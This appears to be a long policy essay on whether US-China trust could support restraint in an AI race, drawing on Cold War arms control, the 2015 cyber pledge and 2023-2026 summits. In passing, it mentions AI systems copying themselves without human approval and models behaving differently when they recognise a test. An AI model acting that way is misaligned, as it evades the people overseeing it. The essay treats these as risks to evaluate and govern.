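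Unofficial US-China contact on AI is mainly among scientists, scholars and former officials. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, cite a count of eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues between 2022 and spring 2024, two of them specifically on the safety and governance of the most advanced systems. Most participants came from foreign policy or the military, and few came from industry or technical research.

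The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI and national security for more than five years, making it one of the longest-running. Its most tangible product is a glossary of AI terms, published in instalments. Shared definitions matter because two governments that mean different things by "human control" could sign the same promise and later accuse each other of breaking it. In the repeated game, if clearer definitions cut the chance of a false alarm in each round from 5 to 2 percent, the chance that AGI arrives during a mistaken race would fall from 31 to 15 percent, even if neither side trusted the other's intentions any more than before.

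The International Dialogues on AI Safety are mainly for scientists and are modeled on the Cold War's Pugwash meetings. Leading participants include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The group has met in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a statement on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction, or copying or improving itself without human approval.

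Some of the same people also write together. Bengio, Yao and other researchers from several countries published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science* in May 2024. They asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics.

These documents show that well-known Chinese and Western scientists can agree on what would be dangerous. They are much weaker evidence about trust, because most people who attend a safety dialogue already worry about safety. If only a tenth of each country's leading AI scientists favoured restraint, and only they attended, they would sign the same statement they would have signed if nine-tenths favoured it. An American who met only the worried Chinese scientists might even overestimate the chance that Beijing would hold back.

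We can learn something about governments from who takes part. Prominent Chinese scholars are unlikely to keep attending dialogues on a sensitive technology against Beijing's wishes. At a Washington event reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed the value of a "green light from the top in China" for official talks. This is much the same as Allport's condition that authorities support the contact. But a government that intended to race could also let its scientists attend conferences, because it would give up almost nothing by doing so.

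Advocates of these dialogues tend to rely on impressions when they claim that meetings build trust. Xiao gives no data for her hope that technical exchanges will gradually reduce mistrust. Camp and Bachman describe the meetings, participants and glossary, but give no evidence on whether anyone left with a different prediction of the other government's conduct. Organisers may have asked participants about this privately. Without participants' answers from before and after the meetings, and some comparison with similar people who did not attend, there is no good way to tell whether the dialogues created trust or brought together people who already had it.

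Even a large change in participants' trust might barely affect policy. If a dialogue raised their trust in the other side from 50 to 80 percent, and their government also started at 50 percent but gave their opinion a weight of one-tenth, its trust would rise to only 53 percent. Camp and Bachman see unofficial talks as most useful for preparing official ones or keeping a conversation going when official talks stop, and neither use depends on changing anyone's trust.

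Dialogues may have a better chance of changing beliefs about the danger. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, told the same Washington event that arms control was the wrong framework for now, partly because the two sides perceive the risks differently. Scientists can work on that difference. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that they exchange methods for assessing whether people could lose control of a model, or for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. If such work convinced both governments that the danger was greater than they had thought, they would need less trust in each other to hold back. Scientists with data can also more easily persuade their own government about a technical danger than about a foreign leader's intentions.

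### A study that would measure trust

Organisers could fairly easily test whether the dialogues change expectations by copying Jones's design. They would recruit twice as many suitable people from each country as one meeting could hold, then draw lots to decide who attended in spring and who in autumn. Everyone would answer the same questions before the spring meeting and again in summer, when only half had attended. Since everyone would have agreed to take part, willingness to attend could not explain a difference between the groups.

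The main question should be about specific conduct, such as "If the United States limited its largest training runs for six months and inspectors confirmed it, how likely is it that China would do the same?" Chinese participants would answer the same question with the countries swapped. Separate questions would ask how warmly participants felt towards the other country, how bad it would be if that country came first, and whether their own country should still race if the other had verifiably stopped. The answers would show whether a meeting had changed participants' trust in the other country, their liking for it, or their view of the payoffs.

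Higher trust after a meeting is not always an improvement, since a participant may simply have been charmed. Studies should therefore also ask participants to forecast near-term events, such as whether the other government will publish a safety standard or report an incident by a given date. If attending made participants' forecasts more accurate, they learned something about the other side, but if it only made them more hopeful, the meeting may have done harm.

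The biggest practical difficulty is recruiting enough participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, roughly the size of the drop in threat that Jones found, a simple comparison needs about 175 people in each group. Adjusting for answers given before the meeting would reduce that to about 63 if those answers correlated at 0.8 with later ones, and several dialogues together could supply that many people. Detecting an effect as small as Lowe's average of 0.08 would take about 2,450 people in each group without the earlier answers, and nearly 900 with them. No set of expert dialogues is that large, so such a study could detect a substantial change in trust but could not rule out a slight one.

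Chinese participants might also hesitate to write down a low opinion of their own government's reliability or a high opinion of Washington's. Keeping answers anonymous would help, and so would asking people only about the other country. A second experiment could test whether the effect reaches people who didn't attend the meetings. Researchers would brief a random half of a group of policy advisers on what the participants had learned, and ask all the advisers for the same predictions.

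## Cold War and cyber precedents

Xiao cites Cold War hotlines and arms control as models for small steps on AI. These cases can also test the theory, because later evidence often shows what each side was doing while it promised restraint.

### The Pugwash meetings and the missile defence treaty

In 1957, a businessman paid for a meeting in Pugwash, a village in Canada, where scientists from the Soviet bloc, the West and non-aligned countries discussed nuclear weapons. The meeting grew into the Pugwash Conferences, which became the best-known unofficial dialogue of the Cold War. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista credits the conferences with influencing the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited systems for shooting down nuclear missiles.

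In the early 1960s, American scientists came to see missile defences as dangerous. A country facing a shield could overwhelm it by building more warheads, which would speed up the arms race. A shield would also work best against the weakened retaliation of an enemy that had already been hit, so in a crisis the side that struck first would have an advantage. This argument was unfamiliar in Moscow, where the armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent.

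Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* checks each claim in Evangelista's case. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument in January 1964 but became more sympathetic later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists. Two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, then helped persuade their government, according to von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics*.

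If so, it took them years. As Read recorded in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, President Johnson pressed Premier Alexei Kosygin for talks on missile defence at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the underlying problem. He was still shocked by a speech in which the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had made a central point of the scientists' argument, that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. Yet in 1972 his government signed a treaty limiting each country to two defensive sites, and in 1974 the two sides cut the limit to one.

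The rival explanation is that both governments gave up something they could not build anyway. The evidence for this is strong on the American side. In 1969 the Pentagon wanted twelve missile-defence sites, but the Senate split 50–50 over paying for the first phase, and the vice president broke the tie. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), defence officials then began to favour strict limits, so that the Soviet Union could build no more than Congress would fund at home. When Congress later seemed willing to pay for more, the officials demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. Using declassified papers, Burr (2001) shows in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, told President Nixon in May 1969 that a ban was probably not in America's interest.

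Soviet records are much thinner. In August 1970, CIA analysts thought Moscow had scaled back its own system, probably because a determined attack could saturate or exhaust it. Rani considers two accounts about equally likely. Soviet leaders may already have thought the technology useless and wanted an agreement for its own sake, or enough of them may still have believed in it for the scientists' warnings to matter.

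The failure to limit MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads with separate targets, suggests that scientific contact alone does not explain why the two sides reached agreement on other weapons. In 1969 some American agencies wanted to ban MIRVs, and scientists on both sides were still meeting. But MIRVs worked, the United States was ahead in building them, and satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile. In 1970 the Americans proposed a ban that required inspectors to visit missile sites, and the Soviets proposed one that would have let them keep testing. Each side rejected the other's proposal, and both deployed MIRVs in large numbers. The same negotiators did agree to limit missile defenses, which offered little gain and were easy to observe.

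The scientists may still have mattered, because their argument was about payoffs. If a shield is easy to defeat, building one alone (T) is worth less. If shields provoke a larger arms race, the outcome where both sides build them (P) is worth less too. The scientists may also have influenced the treaty through Congress, where doubts about whether the technology would work helped turn members against the shield. But Rani finds no sign that the friendships formed at Pugwash made officials more confident that the other side would keep an agreement.

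Officials could rely on satellites instead. In 1983, American satellites found a large, unfinished Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, at a site where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar. This is the favourable case in the repeated game, in which a rival discovers a breach long before the cheater can profit from it.

The treaty improved relations and led to further talks but did little to slow the arms race. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* argues that the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons, signed alongside the treaty, spurred the race and led to a sizable build-up.

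### Gorbachev's concessions

When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, many American officials thought that any Soviet softening would be a pause to recover strength. His first large gesture, that summer, was to stop Soviet nuclear tests and invite the United States to do the same, but it did little to change their minds. The Reagan administration kept testing and pointed out that the Soviets had just finished a busy series of tests, so they would give up little by halting briefly. In Kydd's terms, a state that was only pretending to be cooperative could have made the same gesture.

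Later steps were harder to imitate. Gorbachev had refused to cut missiles unless Reagan kept his missile defence programme within the 1972 treaty. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, argued publicly that the programme would never work and that Moscow should agree to the cuts anyway. The Soviet leadership adopted that view two weeks later, according to Physics Today's *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and Nuclear Reductions*. A treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed in December 1987. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each country stationed inspectors at a missile plant in the other.

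In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. The next year he let the communist governments there fall.

These steps were reassuring partly as evidence of his intentions, because a leader planning to threaten Western Europe would have wanted the tanks near the border. They also made such a threat harder to carry out, whatever he intended. A laboratory that pauses training gives its rival only evidence of its intentions, because it can resume the next day. Giving up chips would also reduce its ability to train.

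Soviet poverty makes the cuts weaker evidence of Gorbachev's intentions. If the country could not afford its army, a hostile leader might have made some of the same cuts. Even concessions this large built trust slowly. Four years after Gorbachev took office, the incoming Bush administration spent much of early 1989 reviewing whether to believe him.

### Did cooperation bring cooperation?

The conclusions of case studies depend heavily on which events the historian picks. Political scientists have tried to avoid this by scoring thousands of reported events between countries as friendly or hostile and looking for patterns over decades.

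*Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) studied relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 onwards. It found that the three powers tended to answer cooperation with cooperation, and that relations improved unevenly, with gains followed by smaller setbacks. A follow-up, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1991), described each country's conduct as a fairly stable mix of reciprocity and bureaucratic routine. Because a government often does roughly what it did the month before, a single gesture can easily have little effect.

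Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff also simulated several strategies in *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*. In their simulations, the best performer was a version of Osgood's GRIT in which one side makes steadily larger concessions. A version with a constant level of concessions improved relations only while the concessions continued.

Schneider and colleagues then examined 504 months of Soviet conduct towards the United States, up to the end of 1989. Their index adds up each month's friendly acts, weighted by importance, and subtracts the hostile ones. A ten-point rise in American cooperation coincided with a 2.4-point rise in Soviet cooperation in the same month, which suggests partial reciprocity. Even this figure may overstate how much one side was responding to the other, because a summit counts as cooperation by both.

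Gorbachev's arrival raised the expected Soviet score, given neutral American conduct, from about −18 to +17. His unilateral initiatives had no measurable effect beyond that, but this is weak evidence against the value of costly signals. The researchers tested whether Soviet conduct became more cooperative in the months when he announced an initiative. They did not measure what Americans expected of him, and the index cannot show that a withdrawn tank division stays withdrawn.

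The same data give limited support to the view that American toughness forced the change. American conduct became more hostile in the second half of Jimmy Carter's term, before Reagan took office. Soviet conduct followed American conduct more closely in the Reagan years, but that could be because pressure worked or because both sides were paying more attention.

Goldstein (1995), in *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity*, used the earlier findings to build a model of US-Chinese relations. In the model, even partial reciprocity was surprisingly effective at creating the conditions for cooperation, across payoffs that included the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. This result is encouraging, but Goldstein kept the model simple by using decision theory instead of game theory, so the rival follows a pattern of response and does not plan ahead. The model therefore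 cannot represent a rival that reciprocates for years in order to cheat at the decisive moment, which is the kind of rival people fear most in a race to AGI.

### A treaty without inspectors

While Gorbachev was withdrawing tanks, the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered American stocks destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, banned developing, producing or stockpiling them but provided for no inspections. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

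The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s, much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that also made civilian drugs and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

Some officials in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed that the United States was cheating too. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he thought so until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no evidence of it. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons 22 years earlier had been genuine, but it had not reassured Alibek because he couldn't verify it. It is hard to tell whether this belief drove the Soviet programme or merely made it easier to justify. If it drove the programme, inspections might have saved the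 Biological Weapons Convention by reassuring Moscow, but if Soviet leaders wanted an advantage regardless, inspections could only have helped by catching them.

In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, met Soviet officials and doctors in the 1980s and found their account plausible. In 1992 he led a team to Sverdlovsk and showed that the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Conversations among scientists had spread a false reassurance, which the team corrected once it had access to the site.

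Western governments got convincing evidence only in October 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In the running example at c = 1, with yearly rounds, detection after 14 years would deter cheating only if the average wait for AGI were about 26 years or more.

British and American leaders raised the secret Soviet biological weapons programme with Gorbachev privately in 1990, partly because they did not want to wreck the rest of the relationship. How much control he had over the programme remains disputed. Either way, his conduct over tanks and missiles was a poor guide to his government's work on biological weapons. A Chinese or American government could likewise prove trustworthy on nuclear weapons and still be racing in AI.

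### The 2015 cyber pledge

By 2015 the United States had been accusing China for years of hacking American companies and passing their secrets to Chinese competitors. China denied it. Washington said its own spies did not steal to benefit companies, so a ban on commercial theft would mostly require China to change its behaviour.

The American government charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014. In late summer 2015, shortly before President Xi's planned visit, it signaled that it was preparing sanctions. Beijing sent a senior security official to Washington for several days of talks. On September 25, Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies an advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. They also agreed to set up a hotline and hold regular meetings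 on cybercrime.

The pledge gave neither side a right to inspect anything, but private security companies could see many of the break-ins on their customers' networks. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. They broke into about 60 networks a month in early 2013, but fewer than 10 a month by May 2016. Most observers agreed that the fall was real, but its cause is harder to establish because the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking for private profit. The American charges may also have made careless hacking more embarrassing.

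The pledge probably reinforced a decline that was already happening. Another company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted break-ins at seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement. Over the next few years, much of the hacking moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were more skilled and harder to catch. Fewer detected break-ins could therefore mean less theft or better concealment.

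In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men, whom they linked to the ministry, with a long hacking campaign against technology companies and their suppliers. By then the two countries were in a trade war. China had less to gain from good relations, and the United States was imposing new penalties anyway, so the threat that had supported the pledge was weaker.

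The pledge had some value. It gave both governments a shared definition of what was forbidden, and other G20 countries adopted the same rule that November. But trust had little to do with its success. The United States raised the consequences of hacking when China wanted a successful summit, and restraint seems to have lasted only while cheating looked likely to bring serious consequences.

### Unanswered hotlines

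The hotline between Washington and Moscow, installed in 1963, got its first serious use in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. When Israel attacked an American ship by mistake and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it, Johnson used the line to tell Kosygin why the aircraft were flying. The superpowers could avoid a misunderstanding even while they disagreed on much else, including missile defence, which the two men argued about at Glassboro two weeks later.

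The American experience with China has been worse. After NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's calls for about a week. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island, and for hours the American ambassador could not get Chinese officials to return his calls. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a direct line in 2008. Yet in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talking.

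China has left American calls unanswered for political reasons, not technical ones. Lower officials may not dare to speak before the leadership has settled on a position, which can take hours or days. Many Chinese analysts also see the American search for "guardrails" as a way to make surveillance near China's coast safer for the Americans, while China would prefer it to stay risky. Refusing a call also lets China show anger without using force.

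In the earlier example of accident reports, a government needed only 9 percent trust to take part. But if answering would hurt a government politically more than sharing would help it, it does better to stay silent whatever the other side does, and no amount of trust changes that. The AI incident channel under discussion in 2026 could run into this problem during the kind of crisis it is meant for.

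Chinese officers do sometimes answer American calls, as they did in October 2020 and January 2021, when General Mark Milley, the top American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Neither side wanted an apology for a recent incident at the time. An AI accident would be more like the collision or the balloon, with both governments arguing over who was to blame. A channel would be more reliable if operators on both sides had standing orders to pass on technical facts within a fixed time, without waiting for leaders to agree on what to say.

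### What carries over to AI

AI resembles each of these cases in some respects, and it combines several of the features that made restraint hardest.

| | Missile defence | Biological weapons | Commercial hacking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a cheater needs | Large radars and launch sites | Laboratories and fermenters | Skilled people and a network connection | Many chips to train a model, few to copy one |
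| Who does the work | The armed forces | The state, partly behind a civilian front | State agencies and contractors | Mostly private companies |
| Legitimate uses of the same equipment | Almost none | Drugs and vaccines | Nearly everything computers do | Nearly everything computers do |
| How soon a breach pays | After years | Unclear | Within days or weeks | Unknown, perhaps suddenly and decisively |

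The largest data centres are the part of AI most like missile defence. They are slow to build and hard to hide, so limits on them could work much like limits on missile defence. Finished models are more like biological weapons or stolen files. Inspectors in 1988 could be sure a missile was gone after watching a crew cut it up, but watching a company delete a model can't rule out a surviving copy. An agreement would therefore be more convincing if it covered systems that nobody had built yet.

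Private developers also change the politics. In 1969, Congress could stop missile defence sites by refusing to pay for them, and that refusal did much to produce the treaty. Frontier AI runs largely on private money, so a legislature would have to pass a law to stop it, which is usually harder than withholding funds. The wording of the 2015 pledge shows how a government can disclaim responsibility for private actors, since each government promised only not to "knowingly support" theft. But thousands of private employees are harder to silence than the staff of a secret weapons institute. One defector exposed Biopreparat, and many AI laboratory employees could move abroad or talk to a journalist.

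Giving up missile defence did not hurt the American or Soviet economy. Slowing frontier AI would delay medical research, software and profits, so each government would face constant pressure at home to interpret any agreed limits loosely. Each government would also have an innocent explanation for almost any large computer purchase.

The hardest difference to deal with is that the AI race could end suddenly, with one side able to dictate to the other. The Krasnoyarsk radar, the anthrax factories and the stolen trade secrets did real harm or could have done, but none of them gave one side that power, so S, the payoff for being cheated, was never catastrophic. The United States could survive discovering the Soviet biological programme 14 years late because it still had its nuclear weapons. These cases show that rivals can cooperate when they can survive being cheated, but they provide little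 evidence about what rivals do when one successful breach might decide the race.

The choice of cases also makes cooperation look easier than it is. Rani chose Pugwash because it was plausibly one of the biggest successes of unofficial diplomacy, reasoning that a few large wins might account for most of its value. That is a sensible way to find out how much such dialogues can achieve, but it doesn't show how often they succeed, and nobody has a list of all the ones that failed. Secret violations add to the bias. A list of successful arms agreements made in 1978 could easily have included the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating.

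## The diplomatic record, 2023 to 2026

Official talks on AI between the two governments grew out of a promise Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made at Woodside, California, on November 15, 2023. Two weeks earlier, both countries had signed the Bletchley declaration on the dangers of AI, and about two weeks before that, Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports to China. The next three years followed much the same pattern. Most steps towards cooperation came within weeks of a hostile one, so a government playing tit-for-tat would have had trouble deciding which move to copy.

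### Geneva and Lima

The promised talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, and the two governments described them differently. The Americans said they had discussed safety and risk and had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese said that they had protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and that the United Nations should lead the governance of AI. Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese chips and electric cars the same day. No second round followed while he was in office.

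In July, Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan, even though nuclear weapons endanger both countries.

In Lima on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries had never said this together, and both published it in similar words. The United States gave nothing up, because it had already made the same commitment in 2022. There is no public evidence that China had planned to hand the decision to software. If each government would rather keep people in charge so long as the other does, neither has much reason to break the agreement.

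Neither country can check whether the other is keeping the promise, however, because the relevant software sits inside each country's most secret systems. The promise also doesn't cover programs that warn of an attack. If an AI system reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to decide how to respond, the president would still control the decision, at least formally.

Sixteen days after Lima, Washington restricted sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need and added 140 companies to its export blacklist. China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day. Neither side withdrew the nuclear statement, so the two governments could keep at least one promise separate from their dispute over technology, though keeping it required almost nothing of them.

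### Retaliation over chips and rare earths

Reciprocity was much clearer in the trade dispute of autumn 2025. On September 29, the American government extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. On October 9, China announced sweeping licensing rules for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The next day, Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff.

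When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, both sides backed down for a year. Washington delayed its ownership rule until November 10, 2026 (Fox Business, *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*), and Beijing suspended its new rare-earth rules. The leaders later extended the truce to January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

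This dispute was close to the repeated game in the theory. Governments publish their export rules, so each side saw the other's move at once. Each could hurt the other within weeks and could easily undo its own measures. Frontier AI development is much harder to observe, and nobody can undo a decisive breakthrough, so the success of retaliation over rare earths is only weak evidence that retaliation would work in a race to AGI.

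At the Busan meeting, Xi listed AI among the subjects on which the two countries could work together, Fortune (2025) reported. But they disagreed about the forum. China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation that July. In September, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, so direct talks between the two governments were the remaining option.

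### Three summits in 2026

Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended with both sides announcing a reset, but they meant different things by it. To Vima reported that Trump wanted China to open its market to American business, while Xi wanted "strategic stability", a predictable relationship in which Washington does not impede China's rise. Limits on chip exports breach the relationship as Xi defines it but have little to do with the reset Trump wanted. When two players disagree about what counts as defection, each can believe it is only retaliating.

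The United States had given China plenty to retaliate against. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on Chinese satellite companies and oil refineries, and a memo in which Kratsios accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies.

On September 20, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. They discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). The Chinese report, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on the subject. A few days later, China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations,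 as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, whereas economic officials ran these. That could help with bargaining, because people who negotiate tariffs can offer something in return for a concession on AI. But it also ties the dialogue to a trade truce that expires in January, and the officials running it know more about trade than about AI systems that escape control.

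Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House published the American account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American wording alongside the Chinese text. The next table compares the two sides' accounts of that summit and of their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19.

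| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails, at Shenzhen | Trump said they agreed on having at least a minimum | Xi called for coordination on security risks |
| Military AI, at Shenzhen | Bessent said they agreed that people must be involved in decisions | Xi said AI must always remain under human control |

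"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue covers ordinary AI systems too, and its name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the usual sense. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is harmless by itself but would do harm if an American official reported an "SI incident" and a Chinese official had to work out whether that meant a faulty chatbot or something much worse.

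The Americans disagreed about how much the Washington summit had achieved. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reported that Greer said the summit had produced no specific new AI developments, and Trump said he would leave AI regulation as it was. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That memorandum may be more useful than the AI channel if it gives officers authority to answer each other's calls.

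According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told a New York audience on November 10 that he hoped Shenzhen would lead to an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. He still described the incident channel as something the two countries had agreed to establish.

After the meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit This Year* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong rules to control AI.

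Bessent described the military agreement in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". An automatic gun that shoots down incoming drones would break the first version but probably not the second. The Chinese report, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a military agreement nor guardrails. Xi may have agreed in private, but Beijing has not committed itself in public as it did at Lima.

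Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese report mentions a session of the AI dialogue due that month. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, by November 28, neither government had explained how the military rule would work. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the agreements would reveal

A government planning to race could sign almost everything on this list.

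| Agreement | What breaking it would cost | Could the other side see a breach? | Does it limit the speed of development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Little, unless it came out | No | No |
| Regular AI dialogue | Some goodwill | Yes, if one side stopped coming | No |
| Incident channel | Embarrassment if a hidden incident came out | Sometimes | No |
| Exchange of testing methods | Loss of the other side's methods | Partly | Only if tests hold up development as well as release |
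| People in military decisions | Little, unless it came out | Rarely, and mostly after the event | No |
| Minimum guardrails | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody has said so |

Testing before release comes closest to addressing the race, but a laboratory can use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. If the model speeds up the laboratory's own research, a rule about release does not cover the most worrying part of the race.

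An agreement should raise trust only slightly if a government planning to race would probably sign it too. Suppose Washington is 50 percent sure that China will restrain if the United States does, and that a China willing to restrain would certainly sign a given agreement, while a China planning to race would sign it nine times in ten. China's signature should then raise American trust from 50 to about 53 percent. Six such agreements would raise it to 65 percent if each counted as independent evidence, but this probably overstates the effect, since a government that signs one easy promise will probably sign the rest. The running example requires 80 percent trust at c = 3. A single agreement could raise trust from 50 to 80 percent if a China planning to race would sign it only one time in four.

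George Chen, a consultant whom Ng quotes, suggests starting with farm trade because it is easy and can build mutual trust. Farm trade may make relations friendlier, but a country can buy American soybeans and still race for AGI.

The incident channel might be more informative over time. If the United States had a 30 percent chance of discovering each incident that China failed to report, and China hid three, it would have a 66 percent chance of discovering at least one. A few years of prompt and accurate reports would show that Beijing keeps its promises about reporting. For now, as Berkowitz points out, it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose, so silence could not count as a breach.

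Leaders' views of the danger may matter more than the agreements. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Xi has been more measured. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump said in September, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). If he puts c at 1, trusting Xi more would not by itself change his choice. His interest in minimal guardrails suggests that he sees some danger, but not how large he thinks it is.

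Personal warmth between leaders is also a poor basis for long-term cooperation. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," but Trump's term ends in January 2029. If Chinese trust depends on Trump personally, Beijing already has a reason to discount it, and Americans could likewise discount trust that depends on Xi.

### Chip controls and the incentive to restrain

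On November 16, three days before Shenzhen, the US government tightened its chip controls again. The new measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. If the measures work, they will seriously hurt these companies, because the rentals add a great deal to the computing power they have at home. Bessent said the curbs on remote access were taking effect.

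In April 2025, Washington blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. In July it said it would allow them, but Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December, Trump agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. After Shenzhen, Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders.

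Beijing could learn something about Trump's interest in trade from the decision to allow those sales, but not much about his willingness to slow down. The decision might resemble a costly signal in that nobody can recall a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre. But the American government stood to make money from the sales, and a government that planned to race might sell older chips for the same reason.

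Chinese officials complain that Washington asks for cooperation on AI while trying to hold back China's AI. American officials answer that the two are separate. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The running example helps show what is right in each position. If c = 3 and chip controls cut China's chance of developing AGI first by 15 percentage points, China's payoff falls by 1.2 wherever the cut applies.

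| | China's T | R | P | S | Trust China needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 5.4 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 80% |
| Controls whatever China does | 4.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 80% |
| Controls only while China races | 4.2 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 40% |

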